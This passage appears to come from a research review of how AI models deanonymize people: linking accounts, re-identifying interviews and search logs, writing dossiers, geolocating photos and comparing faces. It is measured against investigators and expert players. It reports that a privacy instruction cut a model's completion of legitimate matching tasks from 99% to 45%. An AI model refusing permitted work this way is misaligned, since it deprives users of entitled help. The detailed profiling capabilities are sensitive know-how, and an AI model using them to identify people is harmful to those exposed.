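The people in the Hacker News tests had openly linked their accounts to their names, so recall may be lower for more careful users. If the rate of wrong guesses stays the same, as Lermen and colleagues expect, lower recall would also reduce precision. In the invented example, if *T* fell from 0.45 to 0.10 while *M* stayed at 0.05, precision at π = 1 would drop from 90% to 67%.

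Editing the profiles could bias the results either way. The edited profiles kept details that a careful person might never post, such as a colleague's name or a local café, but left out usernames and personal links, which real pseudonymous users sometimes accidentally reveal.

Testing on split Reddit accounts avoids relying on people who had identified themselves, but it introduces another bias. Both halves of a split account were written in the same persona, while a person with a second, secret account may avoid their usual subjects there. The test that split accounts by time also included only accounts with at least 200 comments over at least three years, far more than most people leave on a throwaway account.

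Models have probably trained on Hacker News and Reddit, so they might recognise a user from memory rather than by inference. Lermen and colleagues argue that memory alone cannot explain their results, because longer reasoning improved them. They also suspect that LinkedIn profiles are missing from most training data.

Reasoning can also help a model retrieve what it has memorised, so the argument from reasoning is weaker than it seems. In tests by Desai and colleagues, which allowed no web access, reasoning helped Claude Fable 5.2 name slightly familiar Reddit users. Lermen and colleagues' other reply is harder to dispute. If a model can identify people partly because it trained on their posts, those people are still identifiable, and only users of platforms outside the training data are safer.

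### Interviews and chat logs

Neither objection applies much to one dataset. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists. An AI system had conducted the interviews, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details. The scientists had not linked the transcripts to their names.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to pick out the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for publications that fit each description and rated itself very confident about seven interviews. Li compared those transcripts with the publications by hand and accepted six of the matches. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li sent Anthropic the first examples a day after the transcripts' release, so the models could not have memorised them.

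Finding the publication identifies the speaker if it has a single author, as a thesis does, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Li also noticed that some people revealed little at first, then gave the details that made their projects recognisable when the AI interviewer asked follow-up questions.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews. It named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names to be right and rejected the other two because those academics' profiles contradicted the transcripts. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a Gemini agent and confirmed six identifications. They could not tell whether these were the same six people Li had found, because neither study discloses names.

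The three counts are weak evidence of which agent is best. They depend on which interviews the researchers tried and how strictly they judged a match, and nobody could check the answers with the scientists. In their later study of dossiers, Paleka and colleagues avoided this last problem by having volunteers assess what an agent had written about them. Nine identifications amount to 27% of the 33 interviews tried but 7% of all 125, and a scientist who never described a published project would have been much harder to find.

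Being identified could still hurt those nine people. Li lists interviews in which people criticised colleagues, doubted their own technical skills or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. Li asked Anthropic to withdraw the data, at least temporarily, and to ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the description of the dataset but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

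Search histories and chatbot conversations can also be enough to identify someone. Ko and colleagues gave their agent 40 search histories from a set that the internet company AOL released in 2006, after removing those in which people had searched for their own names. The agent proposed ten identities that the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. This one-in-four rate is not typical, because the researchers had chosen histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The agent also identified one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations. That identification is more reliable than most, because the conversations came from at most 12 people, whom the researchers knew.

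### Comparisons between models

Unlike Lermen and colleagues, Ko and colleagues also gave several models the same linking tasks. In one task, an agent received a few film ratings and had to find the matching record among those of 1,000 Netflix subscribers. The researchers had altered about half the ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. The agents could run code but not search the web.

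| Ratings known | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 79% | 53% |
| 4 | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| 6 | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| 8 | 99% | 99% | 97% |

With four or more ratings, every method came close to the maximum score. With two, GPT-5 did clearly better than the classical method, while Claude 4.5's results varied widely between the three samples of subscribers. Ko and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 often failed to choose between several candidates, whereas GPT-5 used weak clues, such as how close the dates were, to pick one. An expert had to design the classical method, but the agents worked from general instructions in plain language.

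In another test, the researchers invented pairs of tables, such as one of a shop's customers and one of anonymous reviewers. Each table had ten people, and exactly one person appeared in both. The researchers varied the user's request and recorded how often each model identified the shared person.

| What the user asked for | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis of the data | 40% | 13% | 77% |
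| Anyone who appears in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| One particular customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

When the user asked for a match, the two stronger models beat o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They differ from it in size, age and training, and the test doesn't isolate which of these mattered. The pool was also small, with only ten people per table. The top row mostly reflects how readily a model links people without being asked. GPT-5 did so less often than o4-mini, although it was better at matching people when asked. When Ko and colleagues added an instruction to protect privacy, every average in the table fell to 20% or less, but the models also became worse at legitimate work. For requests about one particular customer, Claude 4.5 completed 45% of tasks, down from 99%.

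## How models compare with expert human analysts

Most of the tests so far compared models with one another, with older algorithms or with people who had no special skill. Comparisons with experts are rarer, partly because good investigators are expensive. They also depend on what counts as winning, and four thresholds are worth keeping apart:

| Threshold | What the model has to do | Why it matters |
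|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Match a typical expert for less money | Ordinary people become worth investigating |
| Equal time | Match an expert who has the same number of minutes or hours | Someone could act on a photograph while the person is still there |
| Best expert | Beat the strongest human available | People whom no detective could have found can now be found |
| Expert with AI | Beat an expert who can also use AI | Adding a human no longer improves the result |

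A model can cross one threshold without crossing the others. An agent that does as well as an average detective for a tenth of the price has crossed the lower-cost threshold, even if it takes a week and a very good detective would find more. Even if a model beats the best expert, an expert working with AI might do better still, because the expert may know when to overrule the model. In chess, a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but in 2005 teams of people and computers could still beat strong computers playing alone.

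### Private investigators

Paleka and colleagues ran the most direct comparison with professionals. Their agent takes a person's name and enough detail to distinguish them from namesakes, then writes a dossier from online sources that anyone can query. Deanonymization usually ends with a name instead of starting with one, but it involves much the same work of finding and connecting scattered facts. The agent also linked some people to their anonymous accounts.

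For the contest, the researchers hired three private investigators at an average of $72 an hour. Antipov reports that the investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven consenting volunteers, on subjects such as family, romantic relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

| | Average cost per investigation | Questions answered correctly |
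|---|---|---|
| Investigators, after about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent matched the investigators' score at about one-eighteenth of the cost. With 12 or 13 questions per volunteer, each right answer cost about $41 from the investigators and about $2.30 from the agent. Raising the agent's budget from $16 to $70 brought diminishing returns, with roughly three more right answers per volunteer at about $19 each. That was still less than half of what the investigators cost per right answer.

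This is good evidence that the agent has crossed the lower-cost threshold for online research, though the sample of three investigators and seven volunteers is small. Each volunteer accounts for about a seventh of the questions, so one person with unusually little information online could move either percentage by several points.

The contest is weaker evidence about the other thresholds. It compares costs, and an agent that is cheaper than a detective is not necessarily ahead after the first hour. The agent's 78% is far above the three investigators' average, but one of them could have done nearly as well. The agent did answer 15 questions that none of them could, which is the best sign that it sometimes finds what a professional would miss.

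The investigators had access to AI services, so this is partly a test against experts with AI. However, consulting a chatbot is different from starting with this agent's dossier. An investigator who had the dossier could spend the four hours checking its claims and filling its gaps, and might well outperform the agent working alone.

The rules also barred the investigators from interviewing witnesses, visiting places or using certain offline sources. The agent therefore matched them at desk research, which is only part of what clients pay for. That restriction matters a great deal to someone with a determined enemy but much less for mass profiling, because nobody would investigate 100,000 people in person.

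### The volunteers' dossiers

In a larger part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs, and each cost around $100. Eighty-nine volunteers read theirs in full and filled in a questionnaire. They rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce something comparable. Another 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all.

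A Chinese press account, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), estimates that those 30 hours would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rate, or 22 times the cost of a dossier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the contest because most of the volunteers had probably never investigated anyone, and the shock of reading such a document may make the work seem harder than it was. The investigators had only about four hours per case, so the contest doesn't show what they could have found in 30.

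About 80% of the volunteers found at least one fact in their dossier that they thought extremely hard to discover, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. One dossier contained the dates of two overlapping relationships, which the volunteer said "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". Another included a home address that, as far as the volunteer knew, appeared nowhere online. In the questionnaire, 27% of respondents saw a high potential for harm if the information came out. When asked about AI assistants in general, 42% said the assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% said they should usually help.

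Nearly all the volunteers (97%) also found at least one error. This is compatible with the high accuracy ratings because the dossiers are long. In a detailed check of 20 volunteers' dossiers, about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% could not be classified with confidence. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being false, a dossier with only 120 claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one false claim (1 − 0.97^120).

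In one dossier, the agent mistook a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat for the profile of the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, which that person said could ruin a career. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements assessed could do serious harm. Human investigators make mistakes too, and the percentage of questions answered correctly doesn't show how often the agent or the investigators gave a wrong answer instead of none. Anyone who acts on a dossier without checking it also needs to know that rate.

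One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting false details online, including an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements, a different birth year and slightly altered internship dates. The agent noted in its dossier that the person was deliberately planting false information. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, and checking that story used just 5% more of the budget. The trial had only one subject, and a good human investigator might not have been fooled either.

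### Estimates of human work

Other comparisons between models and investigators are looser. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their agent's identifications would take a dedicated investigator hours, but they did not run a contest between the two. A contest could show that a skilled investigator finds some accounts in minutes and others never. The Reddit study by Staab and colleagues treated the human labellers' answers as correct, so it did not test models against humans either.

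*Profiling for Pennies* compares models and agents with human experts. The result of such a comparison may depend on the software around a model as much as on the model itself. The study's own system, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a photo identification rate of up to 83%, while every other model and agent scored zero. An expert who outperforms a plain chatbot may therefore do worse than the same model inside a better system.

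### GeoGuessr players

Geolocation has many ranked experts, because GeoGuessr sorts its players into divisions by their results. The game's duels are also timed, and one player's guess can leave the other as little as 15 seconds to respond, which puts slow systems at a disadvantage.

Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) tested their system, PIGEON, in 458 multi-round matches against people in a blind experiment. Its typical location error was smaller than that of players at every level, including the Champion Division, the top 0.01% of players. The human players could move along the street, while PIGEON had only four still images covering the full view from the starting point.

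PIGEON had an advantage of its own, since its developers had trained it on 100,000 locations from the game. Only 1.8% of the match locations were within 100 metres of a training location, which is too few for repeated locations to account for the wins. Haas and colleagues add that top players have probably seen even more of the game's locations.

PIGEON then played Trevor Rainbolt, a professional player with a large online following, and won all six games. If the two had been evenly matched, PIGEON would have had a one in 64 chance of winning every game. PIGEON had therefore crossed the equal-time threshold in this game by 2023, at least against very strong players. It is less certain that it had also beaten the best, because Rainbolt was better known for videos of remarkably fast guesses than for winning tournaments.

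These wins are also weak evidence of performance on a single picture posted online. When Haas and colleagues gave a simpler version of their system four images instead of one, its median error fell from 131 km to 61 km. Human players also lose an advantage outside the game, because top players learn to recognise the Street View car and the quality of its cameras in different countries, and a holiday photograph contains neither clue.

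### Reasoning models against ranked players

General models, which their developers had not built for GeoGuessr, reached a similar level later. In April 2025 Sam Patterson, a player ranked just below the Champion Division, played five rounds against OpenAI's o3. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes Patterson as saying that o3 named all five countries correctly and twice guessed within a few hundred metres of the correct location.

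o3 beat Patterson narrowly. Willison points out in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that Patterson had the better guess in three of the five rounds, but o3 won on total points because its two best guesses were so close to the true locations. Patterson tested about 20 rounds in total and judged o3 to be comparable to Master-level players or better. Five rounds against one person can't establish much more than that.

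Patterson also put false coordinates into the image files, and o3 detected that they didn't match the scenery, so it was not simply reading the location from the files.

o3 roughly matched Patterson, a strong human player, but was clearly slower. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Hasnain, 2025) quotes Patterson's estimate that most of the human guesses took less than two minutes, while o3 often took more than four. In a real duel, Patterson could have guessed first and left o3 with too little time to finish.

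A few months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro outscored professional players on points but did worse at naming the country, according to TBPN Digest (2025). This is weak evidence because it comes from a brief secondhand summary that omits the number of players and rounds. The two results are compatible, though, because GeoGuessr scores guesses by distance, using the same halving rule as Mao and colleagues. A guess 50 km away but across a border earns about 4,835 points, while one in the right country but 800 km away earns about 2,926.

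Which of these guesses is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone searching for a house would prefer the first, but an investigator who will next search a national register would prefer the second, because guessing the wrong country would exclude the right person from the search.

### Where the best players still led

In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) dispute that PIGEON settled how models compare with experts. They compared models with three top GeoGuessr players, all co-authors. Radu Casapu won the 2025 GeoGuessr World Cup, and Joshua Diao and Tejas Santanam play in the Champion Division. The players named the country of each scene and listed the clues that led them to it. The models did the same for 500 scenes.

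Casapu identified the correct country 97.3% of the time, Diao 96.7% and Santanam 90.0%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 91.2%, slightly above Santanam and about six percentage points below Casapu, the champion.

| | Right country | Agreement with an expert's clues (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts, average | 94.7% | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 40.2 |
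| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 69.4% | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 58.4% | 24.0 |

The comparison is imperfect because the experts appear to have been scored on only the 150 scenes that all three of them saw, and the models on all 500. Their percentages correspond to whole numbers of scenes out of those totals. If the shared scenes were easier than the rest, that would explain part of the champion's lead. The experts also sometimes used the game's compass, which the models did not have. If the scenes were equally hard, though, a six-point lead is too large to be chance.

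The result also does not directly contradict PIGEON's wins. Talreja and colleagues tested general models and scored guesses by country, and no countdown started when an opponent guessed. PIGEON's matches rewarded guesses close to the true location, made under time pressure. Talreja and colleagues call the difference between humans and machines small and say it probably depends on the set-up.

All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Tests by Mao and colleagues suggest that newer models are considerably better at geolocation, so a six-point gap could have closed since. A rematch between the champion and a model from late 2026, with the same scenes and time limit, would show much more clearly whether it has.

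### Explaining the answer

The larger gap in GeoRC is in the explanations. To score them, a small language model compared each clue in a candidate's list with the clues in an expert's list. The F1 score combines precision, which falls when the candidate gives clues that the expert did not, and recall, which falls when the candidate leaves out the expert's clues. Experts scored only 56.7 against one another because they notice different things, so 56.7 is a more sensible target than 100. The best model scored 43.7, which is 13 points lower.

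The size of that gap is somewhat uncertain. On a sample that human experts also graded, the automatic judge's scores differed from theirs by about 12 points on average. Random differences mostly cancel out over 800 lists, but a consistent bias against the way models write would not. A model could also lose points for valid clues that no expert had mentioned, though Talreja and colleagues think it unlikely that two lists of true clues would be completely different.

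Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a roadside post in a Czech scene as a German design and placed the scene in Germany. It correctly placed another scene in Ukraine, but described a search on Google Maps, a tool it did not have. Llama 3.2 cited a blue sky with white clouds as evidence for the Australian state of Victoria. The human experts relied on much smaller details, such as the striped ends of a bridge in Panama or faint dashed lines at the edge of a Norwegian road.

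Some of these lists scored little better than ones written without the image. As a baseline, Talreja and colleagues gave a language model the correct country and city but no image, and had it invent plausible clues. Its lists scored 18.1, not far below Llama's 24.0.

Among the strongest models, better explanations did not mean greater accuracy either. GPT-4.1 scored highest for its clues but named the right country much less often than GPT-5 or the two Gemini Pro models. The quality of a model's reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for its error in kilometres when measuring how well it can locate people.

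A model that explains its answers badly can still endanger the person in a photograph, because a stalker needs only the location. Journalists and forensic analysts also need clues that somebody else can check, since a journalist has to convince an editor and an analyst may have to convince a court. Bad explanations also make a model's mistakes harder to catch, because a false location can come with reasons stated as confidently as those for a correct one.

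### Forensic face examiners

Talreja and colleagues suggest that the strongest geolocation system might combine people and machines, as has happened in face recognition. Forensic face examiners compare photographs for police and courts, often with formal training and without a tight time limit. In 2018, P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues published the best-known comparison of examiners with algorithms. They gave 184 people 20 difficult pairs of photographs and asked them to rate how confident they were that each pair showed the same person. Four face recognition algorithms rated the same pairs.

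The score in the table is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair showing two different people. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect judgement gives 1.

| Group or algorithm | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---|
| 57 forensic face examiners | 0.93 |
| 30 facial reviewers, who do faster and less rigorous comparisons | 0.87 |
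| 13 super-recognisers, people with exceptional natural ability | 0.83 |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 31 students | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | 0.76 |
| Two algorithms from 2017 | 0.85 and 0.96 |

In two years, the best algorithm went from matching a typical student to slightly outperforming a typical examiner. With only 20 pairs, the difference between the examiner's 0.93 and the algorithm's 0.96 could be due to one or two photographs. However, algorithms are clearly cheaper and faster. The examiners had up to three months to return their answers, while an algorithm can compare a pair in a fraction of a second.

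As of 2017, the best algorithm could beat a typical examiner. Phillips and colleagues also averaged its ratings with those of one examiner, and this combination had a median score of 1.0, higher than the algorithm alone or two examiners together. People and algorithms evidently made different mistakes, so each could make up for some of the other's.

More recent evidence shows that the benefit of combining people with face recognition systems depends on how they work together. In 2023, Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock published five experiments in which people saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system before giving their own. The system was right more than 90% of the time. Seeing its verdict made people more accurate than they were alone, but still less accurate than the system, because they overruled many of its correct decisions and missed many of its errors. The participants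 were not forensic examiners, who might have judged better when to disagree.

The NIST results show that specialised algorithms have improved a great deal since 2017, so current ones would probably do better against the examiners. General multimodal models would probably do badly on the examiners' test, because its pairs were deliberately hard and these models trailed specialised systems by a wide margin in the tests by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel.

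### The thresholds by task

The dates in this table are those of the test or its publication, so a system may have crossed a threshold earlier.

| Task | Threshold crossed | When | Evidence | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researching a named person online | Lower cost. Best expert and expert with AI not settled | 2026 | Same score as investigators for $16 instead of $284, and a higher one for $70 (Paleka and colleagues) | 3 investigators |
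| Linking an anonymous account to a person | Lower cost, by estimate only | 2026 | $1 to $4 for work that might take an investigator hours (Lermen and colleagues) | No contest |
| Inferring attributes from posts | Lower cost, against labellers | 2023 | About 100 times cheaper, with nearly the same answers (Staab and colleagues) | No professional investigators |
| Locating street scenes, specialised system | Equal time. Best expert uncertain | 2023 | Smaller errors than Champion Division players, and six wins out of six against Rainbolt (Haas and colleagues) | Players in 458 matches, plus 1 professional |
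| Locating street scenes, general model | Matched a strong player, but with more time | 2025 | Narrow win for o3 over five rounds (Willison) | 1 ranked player |
| Naming the country of a street scene, general model | Level with one top player. Best expert not crossed | 2026 | 91.2% for the best model, 97.3% for the champion (Talreja and colleagues) | 3 top players |
| Explaining a location | None | 2026 | 43.7 for the best model, 56.7 for experts (Talreja and colleagues) | 3 top players |
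| Comparing two faces, specialised algorithm | Lower cost and equal time. Expert with AI not crossed in this test | 2018 | 0.96 for the best algorithm, 0.93 for the median examiner (Phillips and colleagues) | 57 examiners |
| Comparing two faces, general model | None shown | 2025 | 81% for the best open model, 97% for a specialised system (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel) | No contest |

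## Whether the abilities appear suddenly or gradually

People have time to notice and respond to an ability that grows gradually, but a new model may have an ability that appears abruptly before anyone has thought to test for it. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether AI models' abilities normally appear gradually or abruptly. Deanonymization performance has sometimes changed abruptly from one model to the next, but the changes with a clear cause come mostly from new tools, further training or fewer refusals rather than from increases in model size.

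### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In its examples, models do no better than guessing over a wide range of sizes, then improve sharply. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right, but the version with 13 billion parameters did much better. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected a flaw in its design. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but 540 billion parameters, later passed. If abilities appear this way, the scores of smaller models cannot be used to predict what a larger one will be able to do.

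Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reply in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps usually come from the scoring. A test that gives credit only for a perfect five-digit answer hides the progress of a model that has gone from two correct digits to four. When they scored GPT-3 models on four-digit addition by the number of wrong characters, performance improved smoothly with size. A larger test showed that even the smallest models got a few answers exactly right. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, depended on one of two all-or-nothing measures. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image models seem to gain an ability abruptly by choosing a strict enough measure.

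Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six tasks, they found that larger models gave the right answer a higher probability even while their scores stayed near chance. They still thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also appeared in tasks where the model only has to pick a category.

Later work found that some thresholds remain even when abilities are measured differently. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their abilities with their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered school and professional exams and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell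 to about 2.2. On the two exam tests, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers. Once the loss fell below the threshold, scores rose gradually.

The two sides also disagree about which measure matters. An underlying score that improves smoothly helps a researcher who wants to predict an ability. But an all-or-nothing measure can better reflect the risk to the person in a photograph, because a stalker gains little when the error in a location estimate shrinks from 300 km to 30 km, and a great deal when it shrinks from 3 km to 30 metres.

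### Chance in training

Developers usually train one model of each size, and its abilities depend partly on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting values. In one experiment, they reset part of an existing model with 0.5 billion parameters in 80 different ways and trained each copy on news text mixed with exam questions. The copies fell into two groups: one scored close to zero on the exam, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. Every copy of a model three times larger scored in the higher group. In related experiments on addition, the chance of success rose gradually with size, although a series with one model of each size could show a sudden jump.

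Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they used a continuous measure, so the scoring method alone did not create them. But the worst copies scored below chance on the exam because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so this result is a modest kind of emergence.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small language models during training, with ten versions at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared within a short stretch of training, at a different time in each version. Larger versions acquired them earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never did. The abilities appeared when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into an earlier stage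 of the same model immediately produced most of the ability, which is good evidence that the patterns were what the model had been missing.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, and leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal workings.

These results are compatible with smooth progress at deanonymization. Locating photographs draws on thousands of separate facts, such as what bollards look like in one country or how buses are painted in one city. If a model learns each fact abruptly but at a random time, the total still grows steadily. The author-identification tests by Desai and colleagues are consistent with this, since Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed most peer reviews by the people it had the most information about, but none by people it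 had no information about. An individual could therefore go from anonymous to easily identifiable between two releases while average accuracy rose by only a few points.

### Evidence from multimodal models

The ability to read text in pictures, which is useful for geolocation, does seem to appear abruptly. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. They made 3,000 pictures containing written text and tested whether the models could match each one to its words. Object recognition improved from the start of training, but reading performance stayed near zero until the models had processed about 200 million pictures, whether the whole training run used 256 million or 1.28 billion. In 114 publicly available models, reading appeared only once a model could classify about 40% of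 pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition.

A shop sign can identify a location when the buildings don't, so a model could improve suddenly on photographs with text once it learns to read. But the test by Park and colleagues counted a match only if the right text ranked first, which may have hidden earlier progress. The general models in the geolocation tests can already read signs, so any sudden improvement from learning to read would have come before those tests.

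On other visual tasks, larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, tested 19 open models from four families on 29,386 questions, divided into narrow subjects. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons within a family, the smaller model was ahead by at least five questions. In landmark recognition, for example, an InternVL3.5 model with one billion parameters beat the two-billion-parameter version by seven percentage points. With so many comparisons, some of these reversals must be luck. They were rarer between the smallest and largest models in each family, where the smaller one was ahead in only nine of 666 cases.

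A jump in performance between two neighbouring model sizes may therefore be partly a recovery from a dip. Performance is more regular over a wide range of sizes, and *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) proposes a smooth formula that predicts performance from the underlying language model's ability and the amount of multimodal training data.

### Strict thresholds

Scoring a test with a pass mark can make steady progress look like a sudden leap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses this as *A*ₛ = P(*Z*ₛ > τ), where *Z*ₛ is the continuous score of a model of scale *s*, τ is the pass mark and *A*ₛ is the measured success rate. In geolocation, the pass mark might be an error of less than one kilometre.

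The sharpness of the leap depends on how much the errors vary from one photograph to another. The table shows a hypothetical series of models, each with half the median error of the one before. About two thirds of the errors are within a factor of two of the median in the middle column, and within a factor of ten in the last column.

| Median error | Within 1 km, similar errors | Within 1 km, widely varying errors |
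|---|---|---|
| 8 km | 0.1% | 18% |
| 4 km | 2% | 27% |
| 2 km | 16% | 38% |
| 1 km | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 km | 84% | 62% |

Real photographs are closer to the last column. In the Californian test by Luo and colleagues, o3's median error was 5.5 km, yet about 18% of its answers were within 564 metres. If its errors had all been similar, almost none would have been that close. A collection of photographs therefore tends to produce a gradual rise when their difficulty varies, but could produce a leap if they were all equally difficult.

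The effect is mild in the GPT-4.1 models that Grainge and colleagues tested. From the smallest model to the largest, average accuracy rose from 47% to 77% for countries and from 18% to 37% for cities. On the Flickr pictures, the share of guesses within 1 km rose from 4.7% to 19.1%. The 1 km measure, the strictest, roughly quadrupled, while country accuracy, the loosest, rose by a factor of 1.6. In percentage points, however, the 1 km measure gained the least, so whether the improvement looks sudden depends largely on how the results are graphed.

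In the same study, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model placed 9% of social-media-like pictures within 1 km, and the 32-billion-parameter model placed 31%. Average accuracy over the four collections, however, fell slightly for both cities and countries. A pass mark cannot explain this, because if the larger model had become better at geolocation in general, city and country accuracy should have risen too. The smaller model may have known the names of places but given poor coordinates for them. The averages could also be hiding an improvement on the social-media-like pictures.

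The effect of size was more uniform for street views near cities. Jay and colleagues found that GPT-4o's median error was 43% lower than that of the smaller GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o was also more accurate at identifying cities (12% versus 8%) and countries (83% versus 74%), though none of the three measures improved abruptly.

Average error can also fall a great deal with little benefit at street level, because a reduction of 1,000 km may only move a guess from the wrong continent to the wrong country on the right continent. *Learning to Wander* (2026) describes a method that lets a model examine a scene in several steps before answering. With this method, the average error of one weak model, LLaVA OneVision 72B, fell by 1,074 km, the most of any model. o3's error fell by only 139 km, but its street-level F1 rose by 0.082, the largest gain at that level.

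### Chains of steps

Deanonymization often requires several steps. A system may have to notice a clue, infer a city from it, find candidates, choose between them and verify the choice. If each of five steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole chain succeeds with probability *p*⁵. Schaeffer and colleagues apply the same formula to a five-digit answer.

| Success at each step | Success of all five |
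|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

If deanonymizing someone takes five independent steps, a model that improves from 50% to 90% at each step succeeds about 19 times as often overall, even though its success rate at each step has less than doubled. The first improvements are hard to detect. In a test on 30 people, the model would probably identify one person at 50% per step and two at 60%, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

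The success rate of a real chain rises less abruptly, because its steps are not independent. Someone who posts constantly about their job and town is easy to profile, easy to search for and easy to verify. In the extreme case, every step succeeds for the same half of people and fails for the other half, so the whole chain has the same 50% success rate as each step. Agents can also recover from failures. If an agent notices each failure and gets one independent second try, the success rate of a 50% step rises to 75%, and a chain of five independent steps succeeds 24% of the time instead of 3%.

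A model that names the right city nearly always has the right country too, so city accuracy depends on two steps, identifying the country and then the city. In the GPT-4.1 family, country accuracy rose by a factor of 1.6 from the smallest model to the largest. Among pictures placed in the right country, the share also placed in the right city rose from about 38% to 48%. Together these moderate gains doubled city accuracy, which climbs steadily because only two steps are involved.

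One weak step can limit a whole system's performance, as it did in Zhang and Zhang's authorship agent. The agent never named the right author when it had to find the candidates itself, but it did so for 7.8% of articles when it had a prepared database. Both setups used GPT-4.1, but someone who saw only the final scores might have thought a new ability had emerged.

The effect should be strongest in linking accounts on the open web, which has the longest chains. The evidence there cannot show whether it is, because Lermen and colleagues varied their models' reasoning time but not their size.

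### Tools and further training

Some changes between releases are discrete, such as adding web search or training the model to reason. These changes can make performance jump even if there is no threshold in the model's size.

Web search has produced some of the clearest jumps. It doubled the share of American street scenes that o3 placed within 564 metres of their true location, though the test used only 50 pictures. Training a model to reason has had a smaller observed effect. The reasoning model o1 named the right city for 14% of the street views used by Jay and colleagues, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

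Training a model for the task can matter more than its size. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) describes Geo-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model that outperformed models with 90 billion parameters at locating photographs. The comparison counted only usable answers, so models that often failed to answer may look better than they should. In the same tests, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, so size still helped.

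Access to a database may also help most at close range. *Street-Level Geolocalization Using Multimodal Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) combined general models with material retrieved from a database. On one collection of photographs, this approach beat the best earlier method by 9.9 percentage points within 1 km, 5.5 within 25 km and 3.1 within 200 km. On another, the lead within 1 km was only 1.1 points. The earlier methods used different models, so these figures do not isolate the effect of retrieval.

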